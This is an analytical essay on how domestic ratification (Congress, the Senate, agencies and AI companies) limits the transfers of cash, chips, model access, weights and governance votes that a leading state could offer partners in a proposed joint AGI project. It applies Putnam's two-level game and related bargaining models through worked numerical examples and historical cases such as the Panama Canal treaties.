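# Domestic ratification limits on transfers to partners in a joint AGI project

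## What a joint AGI project would transfer, and who has to approve it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a joint AGI project, several states would pool resources to develop such a system and share control of it or the gains from it. No such project exists, but researchers have been proposing them since at least 2023. In most proposals, the countries with the strongest AI industries, above all the United States, give the other members something in return for joining. A transfer is anything of value that one member gives another for this purpose, such as money, computer chips, access to AI models, know-how, or a vote.

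A leader who promises a transfer can rarely deliver it alone. A president might agree with foreign counterparts on a division of the gains that leaves every country better off, only for Congress to refuse to fund it or the company that owns the technology to refuse to hand it over. By then the partners may have shut down their own AI programs, relying on the promise. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades in trade, arms control and other fields. People who design AGI projects have mostly set it aside, so the evidence has to come from those older cases.

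### What the proposals offer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralized design. A treaty would make the consortium the only body in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing power, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. A state that joins gives up its own advanced AI development in return for some influence over where the technology goes and a share of what the consortium produces. The first products would probably be scientific breakthroughs, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to pass on to one more country. Members would have large profits to divide only later, if the general-purpose systems proved safe. The order probably matters for approval at home, since sharing profits would cost the leading state's taxpayers much more than sharing a discovery that everyone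 can use. The paper deliberately leaves approval out, stating that it addresses neither the political feasibility of the ban on outside development nor the legislative strategy for enforcing it.

A second plan looks more like an arms program. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The allies would help pay for computing clusters that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They would also bring things the United States lacks, such as Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines that chipmakers depend on.

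In return, the project could let users in partner countries send requests to a model running on its own computers. Alternatively, it could send the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and run it themselves. Once the project had trained a model on one generation of chips, it could also sell or give those chips to the partners. Belfield thinks Washington would most likely make the decisions itself and consult the partners rather than give them votes. He points to the F-35 fighter program, which sorts partner countries into three tiers according to what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

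Belfield expects public debate in several countries over so large an expense, and he wants Congress and the courts to oversee the project, but he does not describe a vote to approve it. He concedes that the US government may not want to share at all. He is right to worry about this, but he treats the government as a single actor. The president, the two chambers of Congress and the agencies may disagree, and some of them can block sharing that others want.

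The third proposal has no joint laboratory, but its transfers would serve the same purpose. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate their most advanced AI, keep dangerous systems from spreading to outsiders, and share benefits with states that would otherwise gain little. These benefits would compensate members for the burden of the rules, and could include subsidized use of AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and infrastructure, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed transfer would let a state quit the agreement and keep the chips and weights. On the domestic side, he notes that arms control bodies have always struggled for funds and that states may be no more generous in future, but he does not discuss approval by Congress.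 A podcast episode later the same month, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), came closer to that question with a discussion of whether such plans are feasible amid what the episode's description calls "congressional stagnation".

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things a state can share: the resources that go into AI (computing power, skilled people, data, training methods), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. They doubt that leading states will buy chips for other governments, because those states put so much value on accumulating chips and controlling who gets them. They find shared pools of computing power and subsidies for cloud computing more plausible, partly because the provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access later. Of the five general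 obstacles they list, the most closely related to domestic approval is that key actors have competing interests and incentives.

One further proposal does mention ratification, and treats it as an advantage. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen asks how the United States could make promises that other governments would believe, and suggests, among other tools, formal treaties "ratified by Congress". (Strictly, the Senate consents to a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the president then ratifies it.) A treaty with the Senate's consent may well be more believable than a president's word, but the Senate can also refuse consent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, found researchers divided over treaties. Those who want binding limits on AI development mostly rely on them, and several also want a joint international laboratory.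 Other researchers think states cannot ratify and carry out such treaties in the short to medium term, and recommend voluntary standards and codes of conduct instead.

### Six kinds of transfer and who could block them

Together, the proposals contain six kinds of transfer. The last column below is inferred, because it applies ordinary American law and practice to a project that does not exist.

| Transfer | Who proposes it | Who could block it in the United States |
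|---|---|---|
| Cash, including a share of AI profits or tax revenue | O'Keefe; Dennis and colleagues | Congress, by not appropriating the money; companies, if the money is to come from their profits |
| Chips that the partner owns | Belfield | The Commerce Department, by refusing an export license; Congress, by passing a law |
| Hosted access: use of chips or models that the provider still owns and controls | Belfield; O'Keefe; Dennis and colleagues | The company that owns them; the executive branch, by restricting foreign use; Congress, if access needs a subsidy |
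| Model weights | Belfield | The company that owns them; the executive branch, through export or security rules; Congress, by passing a law |
| Technical knowledge | Dennis and colleagues | Companies with trade secrets to protect; agencies that issue export licenses and security clearances |
| Votes or other influence in governance | Hausenloy and colleagues | Thirty-four senators, if a treaty grants the votes; a president unwilling to give up control |

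Congress can stop a cash transfer by doing nothing, because the Constitution requires an appropriation before money can leave the Treasury. A treaty likewise fails if too few senators support it. But the executive branch decides on export licenses for chips, so Congress would normally have to pass a law to block a decision, and the president can veto that law. Under this executive authority, the Biden administration wrote a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips, and the Trump administration began replacing it in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, advised the Trump administration to keep some version of the tiers and to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states".

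Private companies appear in the table more often than one might expect of an agreement between states, because they own the best models today. Justen notes that the gains from advanced AI may go mainly to firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would leave the government with higher tax revenue and little else to offer. Belfield thinks Washington is very unlikely to take the technology over, because paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing the companies would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. If he is right, a president who promises partners a model needs the consent of the company that built it.

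The transfers also differ in whether the giver can take them back. A provider can cut off hosted access in an afternoon, but it cannot recall weights that a partner has copied, and recovering chips from another country's data center would be nearly as hard. Justen points out that a partner needs more reassurance about a benefit that the giver can revoke. O'Keefe worries about states that quit and keep the assets, and a skeptical legislator would raise the same objection to irrevocable transfers. The transfers that reassure a partner most are therefore likely to be the hardest to approve in Washington.

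### Putnam's two-level game

The standard account of how approval at home shapes deals abroad is *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam. The paper takes the 1978 Bonn economic summit as its main example and describes international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the first, and legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the second. A concession that makes sense at the first table may lose the leader his position at the second, and the outcome has to be the same at both. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, recalled spending as much time negotiating with Congress, industry and labor as with foreign governments.

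For analysis, Putnam divides the process into Level I, where negotiators bargain to reach a tentative agreement, and Level II, where each country discusses whether to accept it. In practice the two overlap, because leaders consult their own side before negotiations start, and expecting to lose at home can end the talks before anyone votes.

Ratification, in Putnam's usage, is any decision at the domestic level (Level II), formal or informal, that a country needs in order to endorse an agreement or carry it out. It includes a Senate vote on a treaty, and also the decision of labor unions in a debtor country to accept an austerity program that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. If the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even if parliament approved the program. Dictatorships and monarchies have ratifiers too. In 1930 the Japanese constitution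 gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. The broad definition is useful for an AGI project because an AI company that will not release its weights could undo an agreement that Congress had approved, and so could researchers who quit when the project moves them into windowless, high-security buildings.

Since all parties must approve the same agreement, nobody at Level II can amend it without reopening the talks. Putnam acknowledges a partial exception when the Senate attaches reservations to a treaty. Otherwise, a senator who would have preferred a smaller payment to the partners, or stricter conditions on their use of the chips, still has to choose between this agreement and none. A country's win-set is all the agreements that would pass such an up-or-down vote there.

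Negotiators can succeed only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap, and the agreements in that overlap are the feasible set. Larger win-sets make an overlap more likely, but they also weaken a leader's bargaining position, because a leader whose legislature will accept almost anything has no excuse for refusing a demand. The claim that limits at home strengthen a negotiator is called the Schelling conjecture.

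Small win-sets also raise the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it ratified. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan likewise could not deliver a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon. Repeated dealings and concern for reputation are the usual remedies for deliberate cheating, but they do little for a leader who wants to comply and lacks the votes. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a leader who has changed his mind has good reason to blame his legislature.

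A partner who doubts that the other side can ratify will value the agreement less and ask for more generous terms, and may exaggerate its doubts to get them. In an AGI project, uncertainty about Congress could therefore lead a partner to demand larger transfers, which Congress would be even less likely to approve. Putnam argues for this effect but does not measure it, and its strength in an AGI project is unknown.

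### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three influences on the size of a win-set: the preferences and coalitions of the people who must approve an agreement, the institutions through which they approve it, and the strategies of the negotiators.

A divided country can sometimes accept more agreements than a united one. Putnam's numerical example of this carries over to transfers. Suppose that a legislature of 100 members could give partners either cash or hosted access. Forty-five members would vote for cash but would rather have no project than grant hosted access. Another 45 have the reverse preference, and the last ten would accept either over no project. Each plan can then get 55 votes, so both are in the win-set, and the negotiator can offer whichever the partners value more. Now suppose that 90 members accept only cash, while the same ten accept either. The legislature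 is more united, but the win-set has shrunk to cash alone, which passes unanimously, while hosted access gets only ten votes.

Domestic division helps a negotiator only when people disagree about what kind of deal they want. If everyone wants to give as little as possible and they differ only in how willing they are to risk having no deal, division does harm, because hardliners make ratification less certain and the negotiator has no domestic group to enlist against them. Cash payments to foreign governments seem to fit this second case, since few domestic groups gain from larger payments. Chips may be closer to the first, because chip companies want foreign customers while security officials worry about where the chips end up. These are inferences from Putnam's categories and should be tested against Congress's record on aid and chips.

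Ratification also depends on who takes part. When the burdens or benefits of an agreement fall heavily on a few groups, those groups tend to have special influence over ratification. When an issue becomes a public fight, it draws in people who have less to lose if the talks fail, and the win-set shrinks. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations. An AGI project would be hard to keep out of public view because it would be so expensive.

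The voting rule is the institution with the plainest effect on the win-set. Requiring two-thirds of the Senate instead of a simple majority almost certainly shrinks it, since thirty-four of the hundred senators can defeat a treaty. The separation of powers shrinks it further. A prime minister with a disciplined majority can expect support for a wider range of agreements than a president who faces an independent Congress, and Putnam concludes that potential partners have reason to be warier of dealing with the Americans. But Congress can change its rules, as it did after the failure over the American Selling Price. It passed a trade act in 1974 that guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on the results of the next round of talks and set up committees through which industries could press their views on the negotiators beforehand.

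Strategy is the part that leaders control, and their motives are mixed. Each wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible, and his own to be large enough for a deal but small enough to be an excuse for refusing further concessions. A leader who wants to widen his own win-set can draw on personal popularity or buy votes with side-payments, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal treaty. Such payments help ratification only by changing votes. By this logic, a modest concession that wins over the undecided would do more to get an AGI project ratified than one worth billions to people who already support it.

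People accept fewer agreements when they have less to lose if talks fail, which is the reason to expect trouble with the United States in particular. In a small country with an open economy, many livelihoods depend on foreigners, so international agreements have broad support almost regardless of their content. Most citizens of a large, self-sufficient country lose little when a negotiation collapses. Putnam infers that such countries, other things being equal, should have smaller win-sets, make fewer international agreements and drive harder bargains in the ones they make. He gives the United States as his example.

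The leading American companies are already at the frontier of AI, so a voter could reasonably ask what the country gains from transfers to partners. Yet those companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Belfield argues that allies shut out of an American project could withhold such resources and slow it down, even if a rival project of their own would be a poor alternative. Ratification depends on how much of this the approvers at home know and believe. A senator who thinks the United States can build AGI alone will compare any transfer with keeping everything, while one who expects the chips to stop arriving, or China to build AGI first, will accept much larger transfers.

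## How an approval limit narrows the possible divisions of the gains

The largest transfer that approvers at home will accept depends on what they think the country would get without a deal and on how heavily they count each unit of the gains that goes abroad. A numerical example shows how the two combine, using illustrative numbers because nobody has estimated what a joint AGI project would be worth.

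### An illustrative bargain

Suppose a project between a leading state and one partner is worth 100 units. Before any transfer, the leading state gets 95 and the partner gets 5. Without the project, the leading state would get 60 and the partner 10. These outside options add up to 70, so the project creates a surplus of 30.

The partner will not join on those terms, because it does better alone. It needs a transfer, T, of at least 5. The leading state gains from the deal as long as T is below 35, since it then keeps more than 60. Within the range from 5 to 35, the size of T determines how the two sides divide the surplus. An equal split, in which each side ends up 15 above its outside option, requires a transfer of 20.

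Now suppose that the agreement has to pass a legislature. The pivotal legislator is the one whose vote decides the outcome, and she counts each unit transferred as a cost of λ (lambda) units. If λ is 1, she takes the transfer at face value. If λ is 2, giving a partner one unit bothers her as much as losing two units of what her own country gets from the project. She votes for the agreement if

95 − λT ≥ 60, or equivalently T ≤ 35/λ.

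The transfer ceiling is therefore 35/λ. With λ = 3.5, the ceiling is 10. A transfer of 10 leaves the leading state with 85 and the partner with 15, so the partner gets at most 5 of the 30 units of surplus. With λ = 7, the ceiling is 5, the least the partner can accept. Above 7, no transfer satisfies both the partner and the legislator. The two countries get their fallback payoffs of 60 and 10, and the whole surplus is lost, even though both leaders wanted the deal and both countries would have gained from it.

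A ceiling that still allows an equal split may make no difference. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, analyzes a similar case, in which two countries share the burden of a fixed project and take turns making offers. If both legislatures would approve an equal split, the negotiators agree on one. If one legislature would not, they agree on the division closest to equal that can pass in both. If no division can pass in both, there is no deal. In the example, this means the transfer stays at 20 until λ reaches 1.75 and then falls with the ceiling. The leading state then keeps more as the ceiling falls, as the Schelling conjecture predicts, but only as long as some division can still pass in both countries.

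The 35 in the formula is the difference between 95 and 60, and it depends on what the legislator believes. If she thinks her country could get 75 alone, the difference is only 20, and with λ = 3.5 the ceiling drops from 10 to less than 6. A partner that could get 15 alone needs a transfer of at least 10, so with the original difference of 35, the deal fails once λ exceeds 3.5. Countries that make essential chips or chipmaking machines may be such partners, but the leading state would also do worse without them, so its legislators should be willing to transfer more.

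Doubt about the vote can also raise the partner's minimum, as Putnam argued, but in this example it does so only if the partner would lose something if the vote failed. Suppose the partner must close its own AI program before the vote and would have only 4 after a failed vote. If it puts the chance of approval at 80 percent, it needs a transfer of 6.5. At 50 percent it needs 11, which exceeds a ceiling of 10. A partner that could keep its program until after the vote would accept 5 whatever the chance of approval.

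### Why a legislator might count a transfer at more than its face value

Part of the answer is that taxes discourage work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the country more than a dollar. *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in 1992, puts the extra cost at about 25 cents per dollar and tells agencies to show how their results change when they multiply public spending by 1.25. A 2023 revision replaced this text, but the office's director restored it in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). With λ = 1.25 the ceiling is 28, well above the 20 that an equal split requires.

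Other estimates do not change that conclusion. OMB's *Marginal Excess Tax Burden as a Potential Cost Under E.O. 13771* cites a range of 6 to 43 percent, and research estimating roughly 40 to 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the ceiling is about 23. This burden is a real cost to the country and uses up part of the surplus. At 25 percent, a transfer of 20 costs the leading state 25. The burden applies to taxpayer-funded transfers and would not arise if a partner bought chips at the market price.

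Delay could have a similar effect. The 1992 circular discounts future benefits at 7 percent a year after inflation. If the transfer is due now and the leading state's gain of 35 arrives five years later, that gain is worth about 25 today, the same reduction that a λ of 1.4 would produce. A partner that discounts the future just as steeply would accept a smaller payment now, so delay tightens the limit only if the legislator is less patient than the partner, as she may well be with an election coming.

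Lobbying can raise λ. In a standard model that Harstad presents, interest groups offer politicians contributions that depend on which policy the politicians choose. Politicians then give extra weight to benefits in proportion to the share of winners who belong to a lobby, and to costs in proportion to the share of losers who do. If both sides are equally well organized, the effects cancel out. If all the losers have a lobby and none of the winners do, costs count double, so λ = 2 and the ceiling is 17.5. Harstad cites research finding that lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill was more effective when done by companies expecting losses than by companies expecting gains.

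This argument is weak for cash payments to AI partners, because taxpayers share the cost and seldom lobby. It is stronger for model weights and trade secrets, which a few large companies own, so cash and technology could have separate ceilings. Lobbying can also reduce λ below 1. If the companies that profit from the project lobby and taxpayers don't, λ could fall to 0.5. The ceiling would then be 70, and the legislature would approve transfers that leave the country worse off than with no deal.

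Another reason is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh 1.955 times as much as gains on average. A legislator with that ratio would accept a transfer of up to 17.9, slightly too little for an equal split. But researchers disagree about how strong loss aversion is, and at a ratio of 1.3 the ceiling would be about 27. The legislator's response also depends on how she frames the choice. The transfer feels like a loss if she starts from the 95 and pictures 20 of it leaving the country, but she sees only a gain if she compares the final 75 with the 60 her country would get alone.

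| λ | Reason for this value | Transfer ceiling | Most the partner can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The legislator counts transfers at face value | 35 | 30 |
| 1.25 | Extra cost of taxation | 28 | 23 |
| 1.4 | Gains arrive five years after the transfer | 25 | 20 |
| 1.75 | Highest value that allows an equal split | 20 | 15 |
| 1.955 | Average loss aversion | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| 2 | Only the losers have a lobby | 17.5 | 12.5 |
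| 3.5 | Assumed for illustration | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | Highest value that allows any deal | 5 | 0 |

None of these reasons alone raises λ to 3.5. If their effects multiply, taxation and loss aversion together give about 2.4, and adding one-sided lobbying gives about 4.9, which limits the partner's gain to 2. Multiplying them is a guess, though. Nobody has measured λ for transfers to AI partners, and Congress's record on foreign aid and military technology is better evidence than a figure calculated by combining separate effects.

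The political burden of a transfer also affects whether the giver keeps paying. In *Side Payments in World Politics*, the political scientist Ethan Kapstein argues that a side payment between states works only if the promise to pay is credible. Industrial countries, for example, have paid developing countries billions less in climate finance than they promised. According to Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, Kapstein found that both sides are more likely to keep to a side-payment deal when the political or economic burden of the payment is small. He expects most side payments to be small, because a partner may need a continuing stream of them to stay in an agreement. By the same reasoning, legislators who narrowly approve a transfer in the first year of an AGI project could reject it in the third if they have come to think that they could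 do without the partner.

### What happens to control when money is limited

So far the transfer has been the only thing to bargain over, but an AGI agreement would also have to settle who controls the system and which rules bind the members. In the working paper *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay study how states settle such policies when they can pay each other and when they cannot. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain without cost or uncertainty reach an efficient outcome.

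In their model, one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to another. The offer combines a policy, x, with a payment that can go in either direction. The more of x the second state gets, the better off it is, but each additional unit helps it less. Each additional unit also costs the first state more than the one before. The model assumes that:

- each country is a single actor;
- a unit of money is worth the same to both, however much they have;
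- there is no limit on what they can pay;
- each knows the other's outside option;
- some agreement would leave the two better off in total than no agreement;
- an offer, once accepted, takes effect.

For an AGI project, let the leading state make the offer, and let x be the number of seats the partner gets on a governing board. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first five seats are worth 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 to the partner. The leading state loses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in control by giving them up, and would lose 20 if there were no deal. The efficient number of seats is three, because the partner gains more from the third seat than the leading state loses (7 against 5), but gains less from the fourth (5 against 7).

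If the two sides cannot pay each other, the leading state offers just enough seats to keep the partner from leaving. In the paper's notation, it chooses a policy x so that v(x) = w, where v(x) is the policy's value to the partner and w is the partner's outside option. A weak partner with an outside option of 11 gets one seat and a strong one with an outside option of 32 gets four, neither of which is the efficient number.

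With payments, both partners get three seats. The leading state adds seats until the next would cost it more than it is worth to the partner. In the paper's notation, this condition is v′(x) = c′(x), where v(x) is the value of the seats to the partner and c(x) is their cost to the leading state. Three seats are worth 27 to each partner. The weak partner pays 16 for them, while the strong partner receives 5 in addition to the seats. The number of seats is the same whichever side makes the offer, though a state with more power to set the terms takes a larger share of the surplus.

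Kennard and colleagues conclude from this that relative power does not affect the design of international institutions where states can pay each other. They are arguing against realist scholars, who expect strong states to shape institutions to suit themselves. Their example is a dispute over cotton. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules and had hurt Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. Trade experts criticized the deal, but it shows how a payment can replace a change in policy.

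An approval limit at home means payments are no longer unlimited, so some of the distortion should return, though this is an inference because the paper does not model legislatures. The strong partner, for example, wants three seats and a payment of 5. If the legislature refuses any payment, the leading state can still win the partner over with a fourth seat. The partner values that seat at 5, but the leading state loses 7 by giving it up. The deal survives, but the two countries together are worse off by 2 than they would be with the payment. In a real project, partners that could not get money would probably ask for votes, vetoes or access to the system instead.

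A legislator with λ = 3.5 might even prefer this. She counts a payment of 5 as a loss of 17.5 and the fourth seat as a loss of only 7, if she takes lost control at face value. But many senators would probably object more to sharing control of AGI than to sharing money. Partners might then ask for concessions that the president can grant without a vote. For instance, a member of O'Keefe's proposed coalition could ask for looser safety rules if it did not get the transfer meant to compensate it for accepting them. Taxpayers would spend less, but the project would be less safe.

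Seats on a board can be added one at a time, but a partner either has a copy of the model weights or does not. The appendix to *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* considers issues that allow only two outcomes. Payments can still prevent failure if at least one outcome is better for the two countries together than no deal. They cannot if the only better outcome is a compromise that is technically or politically impossible. Hosted access could be a valuable compromise between having the weights and having nothing.

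The version of the model in which power shifts over time comes closest to representing a transfer ceiling. Suppose a leading state expects to be much stronger in a few years, when its own AI program is further along, and to demand better terms then. A partner that foresees this wants compensation now. If the shift is moderate, a larger payment up front is enough and the policy stays efficient. If the shift is larger, the payment reaches its maximum and the partner demands policy concessions as well. If it is larger still, no agreement is possible. The model treats the maximum as a budget constraint, but a legislature's refusal to pay more would have the same effect. In the model's formulas, when the maximum is lower, smaller shifts in power are enough to distort policy or prevent agreement. Because AI capabilities change quickly, this may be a more realistic picture of an AGI negotiation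 than a single bargain with fixed outside options.

### When outside options are private

States rarely know exactly how well a counterpart could do alone. In the first example, the leading state might know only that the partner's outside option is between 10 and 40, with every value equally likely. Almost any such partner could gain from a deal that also benefits the leading state. But a generous offer overpays partners that would have accepted less. The leading state's best single offer is therefore a transfer of 20, which only half of the possible partners would accept. Under a ceiling of 10, only one in six would accept.

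Kennard and colleagues show that allowing payments can make agreement less likely. In the board example, suppose that the partner's outside option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 38. If the two sides can bargain only over seats, the leading state does best to offer two, which 53 percent of possible partners would accept. If payments are possible, it does best to offer three seats at a price of 8, which only 50 percent would accept. The leading state loses little by giving up seats, so it offers generous terms when it cannot charge for them. When it can charge, it sets a price high enough to drive some partners away.

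The model's mathematical condition implies that payments can raise the risk of failure only when the money goes to the side making the offer. A leading state that sets the terms and pays its partners does not run this risk in the model. The risk could arise if allies had to pay to take part, as Belfield proposes, or if a partner drafted the terms and demanded cash without knowing how well the leading state could do alone.

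The leading state may also be unsure how much a partner values control. It can learn this by offering a choice, such as a large role at a high price or a small role at a low one. The tiers of the F-35 program somewhat resemble this. But to keep a partner that values control highly from choosing the small role, the leading state has to make that role less attractive than would be efficient. If it would lose too much by doing so, it offers only the large role, which a partner that values control less refuses. *Can money buy peace?* (Kim and Kim 2025) reaches a related result that side payments are less reliable at overcoming private information when one side responds to its rival's effort by increasing its own and the other by reducing its own. That could describe a leading state that races harder against a competitor and a smaller one that gives up.

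Payments can also change whom countries send to negotiate. Harstad (2008), in *Do Side Payments Help?*, points out that a negotiator who seems to care little about a project can extract more compensation for agreeing to it. Each country therefore has a reason to appoint someone less enthusiastic than its own voters, and these negotiators reject some worthwhile projects. He finds that side payments do harm when countries are much alike and the project's typical value and uncertainty are large. An AGI project would be both valuable and uncertain, but its members would be very unequal, and payments help more when members are unequal. Without payments, a large group also risks failing to agree. If each of ten countries had an independent 80 percent chance of gaining from a project without compensation, all ten would agree only about one time in nine.

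People may refuse a deal that leaves them better off, even when everyone knows the stakes. In the laboratory experiments of *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, binding side payments reduced conflict, but 30 percent of responders rejected binding offers, and proposers offered more equal divisions than theory predicts. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but they have voters who care about fairness. With λ = 3.5, the partner in the first example can get at most a sixth of the surplus. If its parliament insisted on a third, the partner would need a transfer of 15, and the deal would fail if λ exceeded about 2.3.

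## When a limit at home helps a negotiator and when it sinks the deal

In the worked example, lowering the transfer ceiling first gave the leading state more of the surplus and then left it with no deal. The economist Thomas Schelling described both effects in 1960, in a passage that Putnam quotes. Schelling wrote that a negotiator often gains power from being visibly unable to make concessions, as when a president negotiates under a law that Congress has passed. But he also warned that a fixed position may be beyond what the other side can accept, in which case the talks end in stalemate. The Schelling conjecture covers only the gain in power, and much of the later research is about when a negotiator can expect it.

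### Putnam's figure

Putnam shows both effects on a single line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries X and Y are dividing 100 units. X's legislature insists on at least 30 and Y's on at least 20, so Y can end up with anything from 20 to 70. Y then changes its rules to require a larger majority, and the extra legislators it now needs insist on 50. This rules out every deal that gives Y less than 50, leaving only deals that are good for Y. If Y then requires unanimity and its most demanding legislator wants 80, no deal can pass in both countries, because X cannot let Y have more than 70.

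Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements over the islands, but each was rejected in one country or the other for domestic reasons. Putnam writes that war was almost inevitable once it was clear that no settlement could pass in both.

The figure leaves out where the two sides would have settled without a limit, which in Harstad's model determines whether the limit has any effect. It also rests on the assumption that a stricter legislature removes only the deals that are bad for its own country. *Strategic Ratification* (Humphreys 2007) points out that a smaller win-set may exclude good outcomes too, so it could help or harm the negotiator. For example, a Congress that refused to share model weights on any terms would also rule out a deal in which allies paid handsomely for them.

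### Sixty-seven senators and the Panama Canal

American negotiators used the Senate as an argument in the talks that led to the Panama Canal treaties of 1977. The secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that a treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate.

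The dispute suited this tactic because hardly anyone in Washington thought that the treaty offered Panama too little, though Americans disagreed about how much to risk a breakdown in the talks. Holding down the rent therefore improved Carter's chances in the Senate, and he could point to the hardliners whenever Panama asked for more. But the same hardliners could also have defeated the agreement. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two treaties by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than needed.

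The narrow result suggests that the warnings were honest. Their effect on the terms is harder to establish, because Putnam quotes them but does not identify a concession they produced. In his memoirs, Carter called the two-thirds rule an "unhappy and unique feature of our democracy" and complained that it keeps many treaties from ever coming up for consideration.

A domestic limit helps a negotiator most when his counterpart believes that the deal on the table will certainly pass and that a slightly more generous one will probably fail. Carter achieved this in 1978, when other governments were pressing him to end price controls on American oil. Before the Bonn summit he sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans, and he then explained his political problems at length to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. He convinced Schmidt that he could not lift the controls at once but could do so by 1981. Germany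 and Japan carried out their side of the bargain, and Carter kept his promise months later.

Domestic politics limited both Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, but only Carter convinced his partners that he could deliver what he offered. Between 1985 and 1987 the German government feared that Reagan could not keep a promise to cut the US budget deficit, even a sincere one, and Putnam considers this fear a key obstacle to economic cooperation in those years.

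### When nobody is sure what will pass

If negotiators knew exactly what each legislature would accept, they would never sign a deal that was going to fail. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, Iida (1993) turned Putnam's theory into a formal model to identify which kind of uncertainty puts ratification at risk. When one government knows something that the other does not, a limit at home may or may not strengthen the negotiator, but it does not endanger ratification. Ratification can fail when the negotiator is unsure what his own side will accept, though he may still do better on average than he would without the limit.

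A simple example shows how a limit at home can both help a negotiator and sink the deal. Suppose that two countries would split 100 units equally if neither had a legislature, and that each gets nothing if the deal fails. Now suppose one country has a legislature with a 90 percent chance of requiring 60 units and a 10 percent chance of requiring 80. The foreign government does best to offer 60, because a 90 percent chance of keeping 40 is worth more to it than a certain 20. The country with the legislature gets 54 on average, which is more than 50, even though one deal in ten fails. If the chance of the tougher demand were 40 percent, the foreign government would still offer 60, but the country would get only 36 on average.

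Early models usually gave only one side a legislature, but *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) gave one to both. If one negotiator faces a tight limit and the other a loose or moderate one, the first gets a better deal than if neither had a limit, and the second gets a worse one. This result generalizes the Schelling conjecture and holds when both sides know how tight the limits are.

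When they do not know, the result can be the exact opposite, and in some cases both sides hold out so long that each ends up worse off than if neither had a legislature. This is probably because every negotiator would like to claim a tight limit, so a negotiator who really has one may need to turn down reasonable offers for months before anyone believes him. Tarar also finds that a tight limit can still be an advantage despite this uncertainty.

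Such uncertainty is probably normal. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, and most American officials did not realize that Schmidt privately wanted the economic stimulus they were demanding from him. Putnam also cites a study of international crises in which decision-makers seldom tried to assess the other side's internal politics and did badly when they tried.

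### Hostile legislatures and elections

A legislature can also be too tough to help the executive negotiate. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, model an executive who negotiates a trade agreement and then needs a legislature to approve it. The possible agreements lie on a line from free trade to heavy protection, and each actor has a favorite point on it. The two governments settle on the point that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement, a standard assumption called the Nash bargaining solution. Milner and Rosendorff find that agreements become more protectionist as the preferences of the executive and the legislature diverge, and that a hawkish legislature can help the executive extract concessions only if the legislature is not too hawkish.

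Suppose that the president wants a tariff of 10 percent, the foreign government wants none, and without a legislature they would compromise on 6. If the legislature accepts nothing below 9, the president gets closer to what he wants. If it accepts nothing below 16, he ends up with a tariff he likes less than 6 percent, and the foreign government might not agree to it. The leader of an AGI project could have the same problem with votes on a governing board. He might want to give partners a few votes to keep them inside the project's safety rules. A Senate that refused to share any control would then leave him worse off than if he did not need its approval.

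When the model includes elections, the president can no longer anticipate exactly what the legislature will want. Greater division between the two then makes failed ratification more likely and reduces the president's influence over the foreign government rather than increasing it.

Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objects to how Milner and Rosendorff combine the Nash solution with a model of this type, because the combination rules out some compromises he expects negotiators to make. His criticism is a reason to distrust the exact terms the model predicts. It seems less damaging to the point about hostile legislatures, which assumes only that the president wants to concede something and the legislature wants to concede much less.

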